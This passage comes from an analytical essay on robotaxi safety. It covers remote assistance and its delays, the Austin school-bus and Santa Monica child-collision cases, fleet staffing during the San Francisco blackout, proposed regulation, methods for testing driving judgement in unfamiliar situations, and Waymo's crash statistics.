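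4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In a video that Waymo's letter describes, a car puts off taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions on their own before anyone answers.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the car directly. Tesla allows this as a last resort, and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Its staff can then drive the car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but when the company wrote to Markey, it had never used the tool outside training.

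The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Delay is the time in milliseconds that a signal takes to travel one way between car and worker.

| Company | Where the staff work | Can they move the car directly? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
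| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 2 mph prompt, unused | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it concedes that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo says that the exchange takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be taken up by assigning the request, looking and answering. At 30 mph, a car travels 67 metres in five seconds. Only 1.3 metres of that comes from the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to reach the Philippines, so moving every worker to Michigan would shorten the distance very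 little.

The objection about licences is more reasonable. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and Markey's office doubts that these show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these workers on local rules and that only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions. Other companies see US-based staff as a selling point. Guthrie (2026), in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, reports that Bot Auto pledged in August to use them.

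None of the seven companies would say how often its cars request help. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote exchanges in 2022 but only 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at getting round them. The company can use the paths its remote workers approve as training data. These workers may therefore be reducing the cars' need for help, but the remaining questions will tend to be harder, and a wrong answer could end up in the training data too.

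### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

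An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus without a crash while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same.

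The car had acted correctly until a human gave it false information. This counts against the view that a remote human should supply the judgement, but it doesn't show that people at the scene would have done better. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, whose drivers presumably had a clear view of it in daylight.

The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the worker was in Michigan and the car had been standing in front of the bus while several other cars went by. The wording of the question may have mattered more, because it combined two questions, and "No" could mean either that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Time pressure is another possibility, because Waymo measures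 its workers on speed as well as accuracy.

The worker also had a much narrower task than a driver. The worker had to answer a question about recognition, not judge whether it was safe to pass a bus with children around it, and the car's software worked out what followed from the answer. Someone sitting in the car might have been unsure about the lights but waited anyway because it was a school morning. A worker who sees one question on a screen and has a few seconds to answer it has less reason to think about what the car will do next.

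The companies say that their cars reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard may well work when a worker suggests a path that leads into a visible cyclist. It is less useful when the car requests help with a question it can't answer itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

It could still give some weight to its own estimate. Suppose the car thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are on, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No",

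new odds = 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

which means there is still a 32% chance that the signals are on. The car should wait. A second worker who also answered "No" would bring the chance down to about 2%, if the two made mistakes independently. They might not, because both would be looking at the same video. Still, a wrong "Yes" costs the car a short wait, while a wrong "No" could cost a child's life, so it would make sense to require a second opinion only for the answer that lets the car go.

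Remote staff can also do things that no driving software does well. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

### Why the car has to wait

Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the collision, but the robotaxi started moving again in less than two. Even with an instant connection, a worker would have had less than two seconds to notice the woman's legs in one camera view, understand what they meant and reply. A surprised driver at night takes longer than that just to react.

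A remote worker's answer can prevent a harmful move only if it arrives before the car acts on its own. The company can't guarantee when the answer will arrive, because workers are sometimes busy and networks sometimes fail, but its engineers decide when the car will act without one. They can make sure the answer comes first only by having the car hold still until it arrives, however long that takes.

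This rule can't apply to every decision. A truck at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, and stopping on a freeway to wait for advice would create a new danger. Aurora says that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That is a good default when a truck can't interpret a road closure, but pulling over would gravely endanger a person trapped under a car. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which moves need permission. Setting off after an impact is an obvious candidate, because the car is already stationary.

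Waymo says in its letter that an alert prompting a worker to confirm a collision should arrive within about a tenth of a second, and that the car will pull over "with or without this confirmation". This is a little worrying, because the Cruise robotaxi was pulling over after a collision when it dragged the woman. Waymo's software may well make an exception when someone could be under the car, but the letter doesn't mention one. Without one, the speed of the alert would make no difference.

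Waiting for remote help also requires the car to detect its own uncertainty, so a remote worker can correct only the misunderstandings that appear on their screen. The Waymo that killed a cat in San Francisco apparently moved because it detected a clear path, and a novelty monitor won't trigger a request for help if it classes a scene as familiar.

### When every car asks at once

If cars wait for answers, the company needs enough people to give them. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars each asks for help every 20 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet sends 9,000 requests an hour and a worker can answer 120, so

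workers kept busy = 9,000 / 120 = 75

If something makes the cars ask ten times as often, the company needs 750.

Even on a normal day, 75 workers aren't quite enough, because requests arrive irregularly. Call centres have a rule of thumb of adding the square root of the workload, which gives about 84 workers. Roughly a fifth of requests would still wait, usually for only a few seconds.

These request rates are invented, but the staffing level is realistic. In February, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 (Waymo, 2026). Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 by September. At the rates in the example, a fleet of that size would need 95 workers. Waymo says that requests grow more slowly than mileage because the software keeps improving.

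On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. More than 1,500 of its cars stalled for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

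The same backlog slowed the company's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), says that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more that emergency workers moved.

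A queue like this is hard to clear. If 1,500 cars each sent one request, 70 workers could answer them in about 11 minutes. But each car would soon reach another dark junction and might send another request, while the same workers also had to serve every other city. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if workers handle each car's request separately.

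Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, though the software was sending confirmation requests that the cars may not have needed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, as a precaution, and kept them as its fleet grew. Its main remedy was to send the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

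In effect, someone at the company has answered the question once for the whole fleet. This takes far less work than answering it thousands of times and is probably the best solution for a known type of event. But it moves the judgement back into the software, where a mistake affects every car, and the same pool of workers must still handle the next unexpected surge.

### What regulators could require

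The obvious proposal after a night like that is to require a minimum number of staff. At an illustrative cost of $30 an hour, keeping 75 workers on duty around the clock would cost about $20 million a year, or 95 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. Keeping 750 on duty would cost $9.50 a trip, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on most days. A fixed ratio of workers to cars would also penalise a company whose cars rarely need help. A better rule might let a company run only as many cars as its staff could support in a surge, or require it to withdraw cars before the queue grows. Zoox says that it already reduces the number of available robotaxis when its staff are overloaded. But withdrawing cars may leave passengers without rides when buses and trains have also stopped.

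Some proposals would set time limits instead. A bill announced by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) would set standards for network delay and for the workers' location and qualifications, and would require companies to report more. Reporting how often cars request help and how long they wait for it would cost companies little and be useful, although they regard the figures as trade secrets. A limit on network delay would do little, for the reasons already given. A limit on the whole response time would help with queues, but workers under pressure to answer quickly may make more mistakes, and the worker in Austin might have done better with another ten seconds.

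Police and firefighters need their own way to reach a human. Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 law has required companies to staff a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would also cover hotlines and training, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The cost should be modest because a few dedicated people can handle 31 calls, as long as the company doesn't also give them requests from the cars.

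San Francisco's emergency managers object to depending on such calls because the calls turn firefighters into "default roadside assistance". The fire department's deputy chief of operations said that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even when he reaches them. An answer from a remote worker could not have moved the Waymos whose batteries died in traffic on 4 July 2026. The city would prefer its "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company's representative wouldn't commit to that at a hearing in March.

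The most expensive proposal is to put supervisors back in the cars when conditions are new or the software has a known weakness. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He notes that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. In November 2026, after California banned its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

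A supervisor in the car can act without a network connection and can get out to look underneath. But this requires one worker per car, which removes most of the savings of a driverless taxi, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a supervisor in the driver's seat, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Supervisors are also little help with situations that nobody has anticipated, because someone has to identify a new condition before the company can put supervisors in the cars.

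### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The companies say that their remote staff only give advice and that the software makes the final decision. This helps them argue that the cars are driverless, but it also makes it harder to blame a worker. If the software decided to pass the school bus, the company that built and operates it is responsible for that decision, and for having the software trust a one-word answer.

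Some companies use the same distinction to avoid a different question. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Aurora and May Mobility replied that their staff don't control the vehicle. But bad advice can still contribute to a crash, as when a passenger wrongly tells a driver that the road is clear.

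A worker who answered without looking would still deserve some blame, as would a driver who didn't look. But the company writes the question, chooses the camera views, sets the workload and decides what the car will do with each answer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Waymo says it immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That is sensible for careless mistakes, but if the question was misleading, the next worker could make the same mistake.

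A fair judgement would require knowing what was on the worker's screen. The companies say they log their remote sessions, and the bus in Austin had its own cameras. But California's rule on storing sensor data from before a collision would not cover a case like that one, where there was no collision.

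## Whether judgement in unfamiliar situations can be tested

The five views lead to different predictions about how a car will behave in a situation nobody has prepared it for, so a good test could help decide between them. Such a test is hard to write because a situation stops being unfamiliar once developers know it will be in the test. If a regulator added a runaway piano, every company would probably have a fix within months, and passing would not show how the cars would respond to another obstacle they had not been prepared for.

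Keeping the situations secret helps, but a company can adapt to a secret test without seeing it. Suppose it has 20 versions of its software, each of which would handle 80% of new situations. It tries them all on the same 50 secret situations and releases the one with the best score. If the versions make their errors independently, the best one will score around 90% by luck alone, although it would still handle only 80% of new situations.

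### A model of an attentive human

Engineers can test a car without specifying the right response to each situation by comparing it with a reference driver, a defined model of a human driver. Waymo calls its model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses the model as a pass mark. In each simulated scenario, another road user creates the danger, and Waymo compares how often its software and the model would each crash and how often the crash would injure someone.

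The model's response time depends on how suddenly the danger becomes obvious. Researchers studied drivers who had their eyes on the road and fitted a straight line to the results:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long a hazard takes to go from its first sign to being unmistakable. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the model responds in about 0.7 seconds to a child who runs out from behind a van (ramp-up 0.3 seconds), and in 1.7 seconds to a car that drifts over the lane line (ramp-up 2 seconds). Lowering a makes the model respond faster to every hazard, much like picking a quicker group of drivers, so Waymo can make the test as strict as it likes. In 2022 the company reported that the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions in a set of reconstructed fatal crashes, and that Waymo's software avoided 75%.

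Lawmakers have instead chosen the standard of a careful and competent driver, which appears in both the draft UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. A careful driver not only responds well to visible hazards, as an attentive driver does, but also slows down before any hazard is visible. California already expects this of human drivers, since its basic speed law forbids them to drive faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit.

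Carefulness is harder to quantify. UN Regulation No. 157 models how a careful driver responds when another car cuts in on a motorway, allowing 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. These figures describe the driver's reactions but not how she was driving before the other car moved.

### The collision in Santa Monica

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 turned the difference between the two standards into a public argument. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo dropped off a passenger by an elementary school at about 8:30 am and then, empty, turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone,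 braked but still hit her near its front right headlight.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the child. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrates the safety benefit of its software.

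The difference in timing was small. If the car and the model human both brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human would therefore have started braking 2.3 metres later than the car, which is about 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

| Driver | Approach speed | Starts braking | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Waymo | 17 mph | As it did on the day | 6 mph |
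| Waymo's model human | 17 mph | 0.3 seconds later | 14 mph |
| The Waymo, driving more slowly | 15 mph | At the same point | Stops in time |
| The model human, driving more slowly | 11 mph | 0.3 seconds later | Stops in time |

The third row doesn't depend on how hard the car brakes, as long as the rate is constant and the same in both cases. If the car had begun braking at the same point at any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. She had also crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so it might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

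Koopman makes a similar point without the arithmetic in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He thinks the car should be compared with a careful driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that a child appearing from between cars at drop-off time is not unusual. Waymo's model measures the car's reaction to the child, but not whether the car should have been more cautious before the child came into view. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman says that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

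Waymo's claim and Koopman's can both be true. The car's quick reaction made the impact much milder, since a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. A slightly lower speed would have prevented the impact. The calculation doesn't show how many human drivers would have been going at 11 mph. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones.

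It isn't clear whether the car had adjusted its speed to the scene. It was going 17 mph, well below the limit. That might have been caution, or the car might just have still been accelerating after the turn. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Santa Monica Next infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, because a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site. But a car that left the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 in that distance with gentle acceleration. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

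After the impact, the car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost at once, as the Cruise robotaxi should have done. The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. Waymo's remote worker called the emergency services before directing the car to pull over. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test of judgement, because the girl was soon on her feet and nobody was under the car.

Federal investigators have not finished the case. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had been appropriately cautious, given the time of day and the children nearby, and into its response after the impact. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. In November, Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet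 se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) described NHTSA's investigation as still under way. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings, which do not give a probable cause.

Waymo has since developed a reference driver model, ReD, that might answer part of Koopman's objection. techyes' *Waymo reference driver model surprise avoid collision* reports that the company created it with Delft University of Technology and published it in *Nature Communications*. ReD tracks what a driver expects and how surprised she is when events turn out differently. Blogshop's *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans* says that ReD can therefore simulate how a human would approach a developing conflict and react to it.

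The test depends largely on what the simulated driver expects. If her expectations come from average driving, she will pass a school at the average speed, which may be too fast. In a new situation, researchers have no recordings to show what people expect, so the simulated driver is least reliable as a reference where one would be most useful. Researchers could instead put real drivers in a simulator, which is slower and more expensive but requires no theory of how people think.

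### Rating paths through rare scenes

In many unusual scenes the car isn't about to hit anything but must choose a sensible manoeuvre from several. When Waymo's researchers built *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of 4,021 short recordings, they asked people which manoeuvres were sensible. The recordings show kinds of scene that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. A robotaxi driving ten hours a day would spend up to 11 seconds of it in such scenes, so a fleet would meet them routinely even though one person rarely does.

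The test works as follows.

1. The software receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and plans a path for the next five seconds.
2. Human raters have already given three possible paths scores from 0 to 10.
3. If the planned path is close enough to one of these, it gets that path's score. At ordinary speeds, "close enough" after three seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road, and the margins are wider after five seconds.
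4. Beyond that distance the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

Poutine, the reasoning model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, averaged 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, almost the same as the score for the paths the human drivers took. Newer models have presumably done slightly better, and they have little room left before they match the recorded drivers.

These scores don't mean that the models drive rare scenes as well as people do. Even a terrible path gets a 4, so a model that scored 9 in four scenes out of five and 4 in the fifth would average 8. A sensible path that the raters hadn't considered also gets a low score. The recording doesn't react to the planned path, so the test can't detect a small error that would have grown into a large one.

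Five seconds is also too short to test some kinds of judgement. When a woman crouched beside a Waymo to reach a cat, the right response was to stay still for as long as it took to find out why she was there. A five-second path can't show whether the car would keep waiting or drive off after a brief pause.

### Worlds that nobody recorded

A simulator can run for longer and respond to what the car does. Waymo built its simulator, which can generate tornadoes and elephants, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive scenes. An engineer can describe an event in words, and the simulator generates matching camera and lidar data, which the driving software uses to drive through the scene.

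Simulation lets testers put a car through events too rare or too dangerous to stage. Waymo does not seem to have published how often its software fails in these simulated events, so outsiders can't yet compare its failure rate with those of other companies' software or human drivers.

The bigger concern is that the simulator and the car may share the same mistakes, because Google's models contributed to both. If neither has learned that a loose piano has no brakes, the simulated piano will slow down at the junction, the car will predict that it does, and the test will record a success. Waymo could look for such errors by simulating events that its cars have since met on real roads, such as the San Francisco blackout, and comparing how the software behaved in the simulation and on the road. That would give some idea of how far to trust the simulator on events that haven't happened, though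 the simulated tornado would still be a guess.

### Changing one fact at a time

Programmers use a method called metamorphic testing to check software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester may not know whether a route planner has found the shortest way across a city, but she can close a road on its map and run the planner again. If the new route is shorter, something is wrong with the planner.

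*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to collisions a car can't avoid. It draws four principles from sources including the Moral Machine survey and the report of Germany's ethics commission, and turns each into a relation that a tester can check.

| The scene | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Two versions differ only in a pedestrian's age, sex, skin tone or height | Drive exactly the same path in both |
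| A person and an animal are in the way | Be less likely to hit the person |
| One lane has fewer people in it than the other | Harm no more people than are in the emptier lane |
| People in one lane are breaking a traffic rule and people in the other are not | Be more likely to hit the rule-breakers |

The team tested the driving system that comes with a commercial simulator at speeds too high for it to stop, such as 100 km/h. When a woman was ahead and a girl was in the left lane, it tended to hit the girl. When a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

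These results show that the method can produce alarming examples, but they are weak evidence about robotaxis. The simulator's driver probably had no way to rank people above boars. The case of the woman and the girl is also ambiguous, because software that always swerved left would hit whoever stood there. Swapping their positions would show whether age made a difference, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

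Two of the formulas also need correcting. The rule about animals requires the chance of hitting the person to be strictly lower than the chance of hitting the animal. A car that avoids both has a zero chance of hitting either, so it would fail the rule despite achieving the best outcome. The rule about traffic offenders has the same flaw. Tang and colleagues clearly had only unavoidable collisions in mind, but a tester would have to be certain that a collision was unavoidable before using either rule.

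The fairness rule, that a car's path must not change with a pedestrian's age or height, causes more trouble in ordinary driving. A careful driver gives more room to a child by the road than to an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. Outside a school, a test based on the rule would count that caution as discrimination and fail a car for doing what Koopman says the Waymo in Santa Monica should have done.

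The method seems more valuable than these four rules because it can test an unfamiliar situation without anyone deciding on the perfect response. A tester could show a car two versions of the moment after an impact, one with a shoe visible beside the wheel, and check that it waits longer in that version. She could have a woman crouch by the bumper to tie a lace, then crouch to peer underneath. She should also change things that don't matter, such as the colour of the woman's coat, and check that the car's behaviour stays the same. Foutter and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind when they erased a fallen tree to see whether the planned path changed.

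A car can pass every comparison and still drive badly. If it waits one second when there is no shoe and two seconds when there is one, the change is in the right direction, but the person under the car is no safer. Each comparison also requires someone to think of a fact worth changing.

### Scoring a path by the reasons it respects

Suryana and colleagues' method, which ranked a close overtake of a slow cyclist above waiting behind her, can serve as a test too. Its purpose comes from an idea called meaningful human control, which holds, among other things, that a machine's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. With three people involved, a path T gets the score

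S(T) = B × (w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T))

Each F measures, from 0 to 1, how well the path respects one person's reason, averaged over the manoeuvre. Each w is that person's weight. B is a penalty for uneven weights and is zero if anyone's weight is zero.

A regulator could apply the formula to a car's planned paths without seeing the source code. Suryana and colleagues also suggest using it in reverse, to infer from a car's choices which weights it seems to be using. This would be useful for an end-to-end system, whose builders may not know what those weights are.

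The detailed choices in the formula matter a great deal. The policymaker in the overtaking example cares about keeping to the lane, but a car three metres on the wrong side of the line still scores

e^(−0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.55

for compliance at that moment. A police officer might give it zero, and the researchers acknowledge that some people see compliance as all or nothing. The balance penalty is also weaker than it looks. B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the score of every path by the same amount. Unless it is zero, it can't change which path comes out best.

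The method is hard to apply to unfamiliar situations because someone must list the people and their reasons in advance. A tester who had used it on the evening Kit Kat died might have listed a waiting passenger, the city's traffic department and a pedestrian who wanted to keep her distance from the car. The car's departure would have scored well with all three. The woman knew about the cat, and that was the reason that mattered, but the tester would have listed it only if they had known about the cat too.

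### What a clean record can show

A fleet's own record might seem better than any of these tests, because the road supplies situations that nobody chose. But a clean record is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose some kind of failure happens at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

If the rate is high, a clean record would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. At the limit,

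e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

So if nothing has happened in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. A type of failure that never occurred in that distance could still have a rate as high as one in 73 million miles. NHTSA says the total passed 100 million in July 2025, so the fleet has averaged about three million miles a week since then. At that pace, a type of failure not yet seen could happen about twice a year.

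The rule also assumes that the software and the mix of roads stayed the same, and that someone would have noticed the failure. In 2025 NHTSA investigated a single incident in which a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* quotes the regulator as saying that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high", given how far the cars had driven. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* then reported that schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Before people started checking, the company could have sincerely reported almost no such violations.

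Waymo's update gives reason to worry about relying on tests, even of familiar situations. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars by November 2025, and it presumably tested the update first. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the violations had come after the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is good news, but citations don't include violations that nobody caught.

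### Counting what has appeared only once

The rule of three works for a failure that someone can name. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating how much remains unseen, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. A company could use it on a log of unusual events, for example if engineers had sorted 1,000 events into 150 types.

| Times the type appears in the log | Number of types | Number of events |
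|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 30 | 60 |
| 3 to 10 | 40 | 200 |
| More than 10 | 20 | 680 |

The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of events. To see why this works, take one event out of the log at random and pretend that it is the next one to happen. It is new to the rest of the log only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of 60 events in 1,000.

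If a car meets something unusual every 10,000 miles and the fleet drives three million miles a week, it has 300 unusual events a week, and about 18 will be of types that it has never met. Fixing all 150 known types wouldn't change that. Anne Chao, another statistician, worked out a rough minimum for the number of types still missing from the log. With N₂ as the number of types seen exactly twice, it is

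N₁² / (2 × N₂) = 60² / (2 × 30) = 60

This could help settle the argument over Brown's claim that unusual situations never run out, because it measures how quickly new types of situation become rarer. If the share of new types fell from 6% to 0.1% as the log grew from 1,000 events to 100,000, fixing cases one at a time would be working quite well. If it stayed near 6%, Brown would have a strong case. Robotaxi companies must already have the logs needed to calculate this, and publishing two or three totals would reveal little about their technology.

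The estimate would need an independent auditor, because it depends on how engineers sort the events. A company that used broad categories, filing the piano under "large object in road", could have almost no types that appear only once. Events that come in clusters also distort the estimate. If the company logged each of the 1,500 cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout as a separate event, the estimate would drop from 6% to about 2.4%, even though the fleet would be no better prepared for anything else. The log also leaves out any event in which a car confidently misreads something and drives past without incident.

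### What a convincing test would look like

The best test would probably combine parts of each of these methods. It would mainly compare how a frozen version of the software and careful human drivers handle new situations that outsiders have invented from familiar parts, since this comparison could count against Brown's view. School crossing guards and paramedics would be good at inventing them, and children might be too. Most of the situations would have to run in a simulator, with a few restaged on a closed track to check that the simulator was realistic.

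Each situation would come in two versions that differed in one fact, such as whether a bystander was pointing under the car or at a shop. The car would be compared with several dozen human drivers, so that no one person had to decide the right answer. The recording would start well before the hazard appeared, because in Santa Monica the approach speed mattered more than the reaction. It would continue until the car had dealt with the aftermath, because the worst of the Cruise crash came after the car had stopped. In some situations stopping would have to be the wrong choice, for example because a fire engine was behind the car, or else a car that stopped whenever anything odd happened would score very well.

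The rule of three also gives a rough size for the test. If a car had no serious failures in 30 situations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. With no serious failures in 300 situations, that bound falls to 1%. Inventing 300 situations is a lot of work, but one team could do it in a few months. The bound would apply only to the sort of situation the inventors come up with, so a regulator should also ask for the number of one-off events in the company's log, to see whether cars were meeting situations on the road that the inventors had missed.

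The regulator could publish each set of situations after using it once, so that companies could train on it and make their cars a little safer. Robotaxi companies change their software often, so the regulator would need either a steady supply of new situations or a rule about which updates are big enough to require another test.

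## Whether a good average safety record makes up for failures in unfamiliar situations

Until somebody runs a test like that, the best evidence about robotaxis is how often they crash. Waymo reports that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, it may not matter much whether a car has anything like human judgement. Yet the same cars have driven past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. Some of these failures continued after Waymo updated its software to prevent them.

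### The record on crashes

Waymo's comparison covers the 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, about 32% of the total. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

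| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could explain part of the gap. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average behind a count of three. That is 85% to 99% below the 58 crashes expected. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Both ranges ignore any error in the human figures. Those figures include a correction for unreported crashes, but without it the reduction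 in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, by 48%, and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't say how often its car was in front. If it usually was, unexpected braking might partly explain the smaller drop.

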